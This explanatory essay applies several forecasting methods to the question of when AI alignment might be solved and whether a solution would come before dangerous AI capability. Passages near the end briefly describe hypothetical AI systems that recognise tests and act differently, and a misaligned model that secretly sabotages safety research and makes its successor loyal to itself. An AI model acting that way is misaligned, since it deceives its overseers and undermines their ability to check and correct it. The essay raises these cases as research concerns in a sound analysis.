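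| Polio eradication | Even very rare failures matter | Health workers can count cases | over 3 |
| HIV vaccine | The target keeps changing | A virus can't recognise a test | over 2.9 |
| COVID-19 vaccine | The problem is urgent, and earlier work helps | Trials gave a clear answer within months | 0.54 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Developers use much the same models and methods | Judges can mark the answers | about 0.2 |

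A pessimist can cite the first three rows and an optimist the last two. The olympiad is the closest technical match, but people could easily check its answers, and they may be unable to check those of very capable AI systems.

### Reference-class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky proposed correcting the planning fallacy by starting from how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, explains how he turned this idea into a procedure for the British government. The planner chooses a class of similar past projects, works out how much their results varied, and places the new project within that range.

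Kahneman was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years, 3.2 times its longest estimate.

Flyvbjerg's procedure for transport projects corrects cost estimates rather than dates. He used the overruns of 172 past road projects to calculate how much planners should add to a budget. Adding 15% leaves a 50% chance of overspending, adding 32% leaves a 20% chance, and adding 45% leaves a 10% chance. For rail projects, the corresponding additions are 40%, 57% and 68%.

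To correct a forecast date, one can multiply the estimated time by the slippage ratio that matches the risk one accepts. An illustrative sample of ratios could include seven forecasts and targets that were too early: driverless taxis (1.6), the first HIV vaccine trial (1.7), translation with human correction (2.0), a machine that reads print (3.4), a theorem proved by computer (3.9), a computer chess champion (4.0) and a malaria vaccine (7.4). It could also include four quick successes: Go (0.18), olympiad gold (0.2), the Putnam competition (0.28) and the COVID-19 vaccine (0.54). The Kaplan–Meier method can then account for two censored cases, an AIDS vaccine (over 2.9) and fusion power (over 3.5).

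| Cases | Median ratio | A ten-year estimate becomes | With at most a 20% risk of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven late ones | 3.4 | 34 years | 40 years |
| Late ones and quick successes | 1.7 | 17 years | 39 years |
| Late ones and censored cases | 3.9 | 39 years | 40 years |
| All thirteen | 2.0 | 20 years | 40 years |

The central estimate can more than double depending on which cases are included, and none of these sets is a fair sample. The last column is stable only because it always depends on the predictions about the theorem and the chess champion, which Simon and Newell made in the same speech.

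A forecaster may want to adjust the result because alignment differs from the past cases. According to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), the method assumes a new project will do no better or worse than similar ones did. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that adjustments can bring the optimism back unless planners base them on objective evidence.

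A milder version, which *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes, starts with the forecaster's own estimate and moves it towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between such estimates and the actual results. If the forecaster says 10 years, the class average is 30 and *r* is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 20 years. The correlation was 0.77 for Buehler's students, but they were predicting when they would finish their own assignments. Nobody seems to have measured it for unsolved research problems.

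Flyvbjerg admits that the right reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. He thinks this seldom matters, because most projects use familiar technology. That is true of a tram line, but alignment involves unfamiliar technology, so forecasts of it still face this difficulty.

### Laplace's rule and semi-informative priors

Another method ignores other problems and uses only how long people have worked on this one. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, assumes that a problem has the same unknown chance of being solved each year, and that every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start. After *T* years without success, the chance of failing again next year is (T + 1) ÷ (T + 2). Multiplying the chances of failure for the next *n* years gives

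chance of success within n more years = n ÷ (n + T + 1)

The estimated chance of solving alignment in the next ten years depends on when serious work began, and neither 2014 nor 2001 is obviously wrong. Counting from 2014, when Bostrom published a well-known book on superintelligence, gives 12 years of failure and a chance of 10 ÷ 23, or 43%. Counting from 2001, when Yudkowsky published an early proposal for "Friendly AI", gives 10 ÷ 36, or 28%.

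Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found a worse problem when he applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no higher cost. The rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. The result also depends on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%, and counting in two-year periods lowers it to 83%.

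Davidson's solution was to choose a more sensible chance for the first year, using other problems as a guide. If that chance is 1/N and beliefs change with failure as they do under Laplace's rule, the formula becomes

chance of success within n more years = n ÷ (N + T + n − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The table applies the formula to alignment, using some of the figures Davidson considered for AGI.

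| Chance in the first year | Basis | Within ten years, starting in 2014 | Within ten years, starting in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Laplace's rule | 43% | 28% |
| 1/76 | Median of 75 years for 11 successful research efforts | 10% | 9% |
| 1/170 | Notable mathematical conjectures | 5% | 5% |
| 1/300 | Davidson's central figure for AGI | 3% | 3% |

The forecast now depends heavily on the first-year chance and very little on the starting year. Davidson based that chance on evidence he called fairly weak. For instance, his list of 11 research efforts contains only successes, so he allowed for a longer wait.

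The first-year chance in a semi-informative prior is partly a way of stating a guess about the median wait. If the first-year chance is 1/76, for example, the median wait is 75 years. A reader who commented on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, therefore went too far in objecting that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial", let alone to give it a sensible probability.

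A more serious weakness is that the method, by design, leaves out how close researchers seem to be. In 2021 Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%. Metaculus forecasters now expect a weaker kind of general AI by 2028, largely because they have seen how much AI systems have improved. Alignment researchers have also learned a lot since 2014, though they disagree about how much of it will help with systems smarter than people.

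### Spreading belief over the scale of the effort

Calendar years are a poor measure of work if the number of researchers is changing. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed a method for problems so unfamiliar that nobody knows even roughly how much effort they need. It treats each doubling of the total effort as equally likely to bring success. If the problem needs at least *x* and at most *y* units of work, then

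chance of success before z units = log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

Suppose alignment needs somewhere between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years. These numbers are made up, but they span four factors of ten, which fits the kind of ignorance Cotton-Barratt had in mind. If people have already done 10,000 researcher-years of work without solving it, the lower limit rises to 10,000. The chance that another 10,000 will be enough is log(2) ÷ log(1,000), or 10%.

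At 1,000 researcher-years a year, that work would take a decade. If AI agents increased the rate tenfold, the total after a decade would be 110,000 researcher-years, and the chance of success would be log(11) ÷ log(1,000), or 35%. So ten times as much work would make success only about 3.5 times as likely, even if the agents' work were as good as people's.

The answer depends on the upper limit, which is a guess. Raising the limit from 10 million to a billion lowers the answer from 10% to 6%. Cotton-Barratt also says the method fails for problems that turn out to be impossible, that include a long routine task that sets a minimum, or that have a slow but certain solution that sets a maximum. A reader commenting on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why difficulty should follow the closely related distribution that Cotton-Barratt had started from, and whether any set of solved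 problems does. That is a fair question, because although the method is a reasonable way to express ignorance, it isn't a finding about how hard problems are.

### Widening the interval

If the direction of the error is unclear, a forecaster can keep the central date and widen the range around it. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that reference-class forecasting moves the best guess towards the class average and widens the range to match that of the class. A forecaster who keeps the central date makes only the second change.

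Fye and colleagues found that 38–39% of technology forecasts of up to ten years came true within 30% of the forecast time, which gives a rough idea of how wide the range for alignment should be. If the forecasters had no bias and their errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 80% of outcomes would fall between 0.46 and 2.2 times the forecast. A ten-year forecast for alignment would then have a range of about 4.6 to 22 years. The average wait would rise to about 12 years, because a solution can come decades late but at most ten years early.

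For forecasts longer than ten years, the success rate was only 14%. The same calculation then gives a range of about 1 to 95 years, which is too wide to be useful for planning. A ten-year forecast is on the border between the two groups, so even this cautious method depends on the choice of past cases. The method also leaves the central date unchanged, so it would not correct any bias in that date.

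### Whether alignment comes before dangerous capability

The date of a solution matters less than whether it comes before AI systems are capable enough to be dangerous. Suppose a forecaster expects alignment to be solved in 8 years and AI systems to become dangerous in 10.

| Correction | Alignment | Dangerous capability | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 10 years | Alignment, by 2 years |
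| Multiply both by 1.5 | 12 years | 15 years | Alignment, by 3 years |
| Multiply only alignment by 1.5 | 12 years | 10 years | Capability, by 2 years |

With these dates, the order reverses whenever the factor for alignment is more than 1.25 times the factor for capability. Correcting only the alignment forecast therefore requires evidence that the two forecasts have different errors.

Uncertainty makes the reversal less dramatic, because the chance that alignment comes first is fairly close to even with or without the correction. Suppose each date has about a two-thirds chance of being right within a factor of two, and the two errors are independent. The chance is then 59% before the correction, and 43% if one multiplies only the alignment forecast by 1.5.

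Until about 2024, AI reached many test scores sooner than forecast, which is some evidence that capability forecasts were too late. These errors are probably relevant to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, since Epoch AI found that people who expected it before 2030 also tended to forecast higher test scores.

Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it did. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares a scenario of very fast progress with what happened. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but many other measures were behind the scenario. The length of coding tasks that AI systems could complete 80% of the time grew 1.04 times as fast as the group's model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph the group had published, which contained an error. The right correction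 to a forecast of AI capability therefore seems to depend on who made it. A typical researcher's date from 2022 should probably be earlier, while an enthusiast's date from 2025 should perhaps be later.

A forecasting method can also bias the result. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied estimates for ten necessary events and put the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work cheaply by 2043 at 0.4%. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", though they thought their estimates were fair. The same method could make solving alignment look unlikely, since ten conditions that each have an 80% chance give a joint chance of 11%. Using it to forecast only one of the two, alignment or this kind of AI, would make that one seem to come later, regardless of the evidence.

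There is hardly any evidence about whether alignment forecasts tend to be too early or too late. In the Hypermind contest, AI improved faster than forecast at mathematics but more slowly than forecast at resisting attacks. The second result fits the view that safety lags behind, but it comes from one test of image classifiers, and the forecast was off by less than four percentage points.

Some researchers have become more optimistic instead. Transformer reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. His estimates have no dates, but the change suggests that he had overestimated the difficulty. This evidence is far too weak to justify multiplying alignment forecasts by 1.5 while leaving capability forecasts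 unchanged. It also doesn't justify assuming that the errors in the two kinds of forecast are equal.

This uncertainty is not a reason to wait. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that people who don't know when they will face a risk should prefer earlier work, other things being equal, and should prioritise risks that might come early. One of his reasons was that more people will probably work on these risks later.

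### What may set alignment apart

One argument for a larger correction is that alignment differs from past problems in ways that cause delay. For example, there is no agreed criterion for when it is solved. According to *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, there is also no consensus on how hard the problem is, and the harder it is, the harder it will be to verify that an AI system is aligned.

People disagreed about what counted as solving machine translation, as they do about alignment, but researchers could still choose a test and measure progress. The lack of an agreed criterion makes a forecast hard to score, but it doesn't show that the forecast is too early. Forecasts could even look too late if developers announce success before they have solved the problem.

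Poor feedback is a better reason to expect delay. Stuart Russell has said that companies need to make AI systems "millions of times safer". By the same arithmetic as for driverless cars, a company would need to watch about three million tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence if the system could recognise a test. Feedback would also be poor for the systems Hubinger worries about, whose work people can't check, because their developers won't know which faults to fix.

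One reply is that researchers can practise on "model organisms", AI models that they have deliberately given a fault they know how to detect. Another comes from Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, as engineers do when a bridge falls. He adds that an aligned model can help people align the next one, which will be only slightly smarter.

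In the discussion under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope. But he worries that a misaligned model could secretly sabotage safety research and make its successor loyal to it instead of to people, which would leave developers with no more chances to learn. He also thinks progress is exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps growing.

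Another commenter answered that whether the gap grows depends on the units. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles at a steady rate, the gap grows in hours but stays the same on a logarithmic scale. Their disagreement depends on how hard it is for one model to check the next, which neither scale measures directly.

Alignment also has a deadline. A fusion plant that opens thirty years late is still useful, but a way to align AI may be useless if it comes after a dangerous system has been built. Because being late is much worse for alignment, planners should use a correction large enough to make lateness unlikely, rather than the median correction.

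Deadlines can also bring money and effort, as they did for the atomic bomb and COVID-19 vaccines. But companies that fear losing a race may respond to a deadline by spending less time on safety.

AI systems can do some of the research, and this feature of alignment has the least precedent. It could make alignment much faster than past problems, but AI can speed up capability research too. In the example where alignment takes 8 years and dangerous capability takes 10, suppose AI starts helping after year 4. If it doubles the speed of both kinds of research, alignment comes after 6 years and dangerous capability after 7. If it doubles the speed of capability research but makes alignment research only 25% faster, dangerous capability comes after 7 years and alignment after 7.2.

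The second case is plausible because capability researchers can usually score their results quickly, while alignment researchers often can't. Hubinger supports using AI for alignment research, but he expects that people will still have to do much of the work when the hard problems arrive. People may also have to solve some of those problems before they can trust an AI to do alignment research, and in a race the AI may then have little time to work on the rest.
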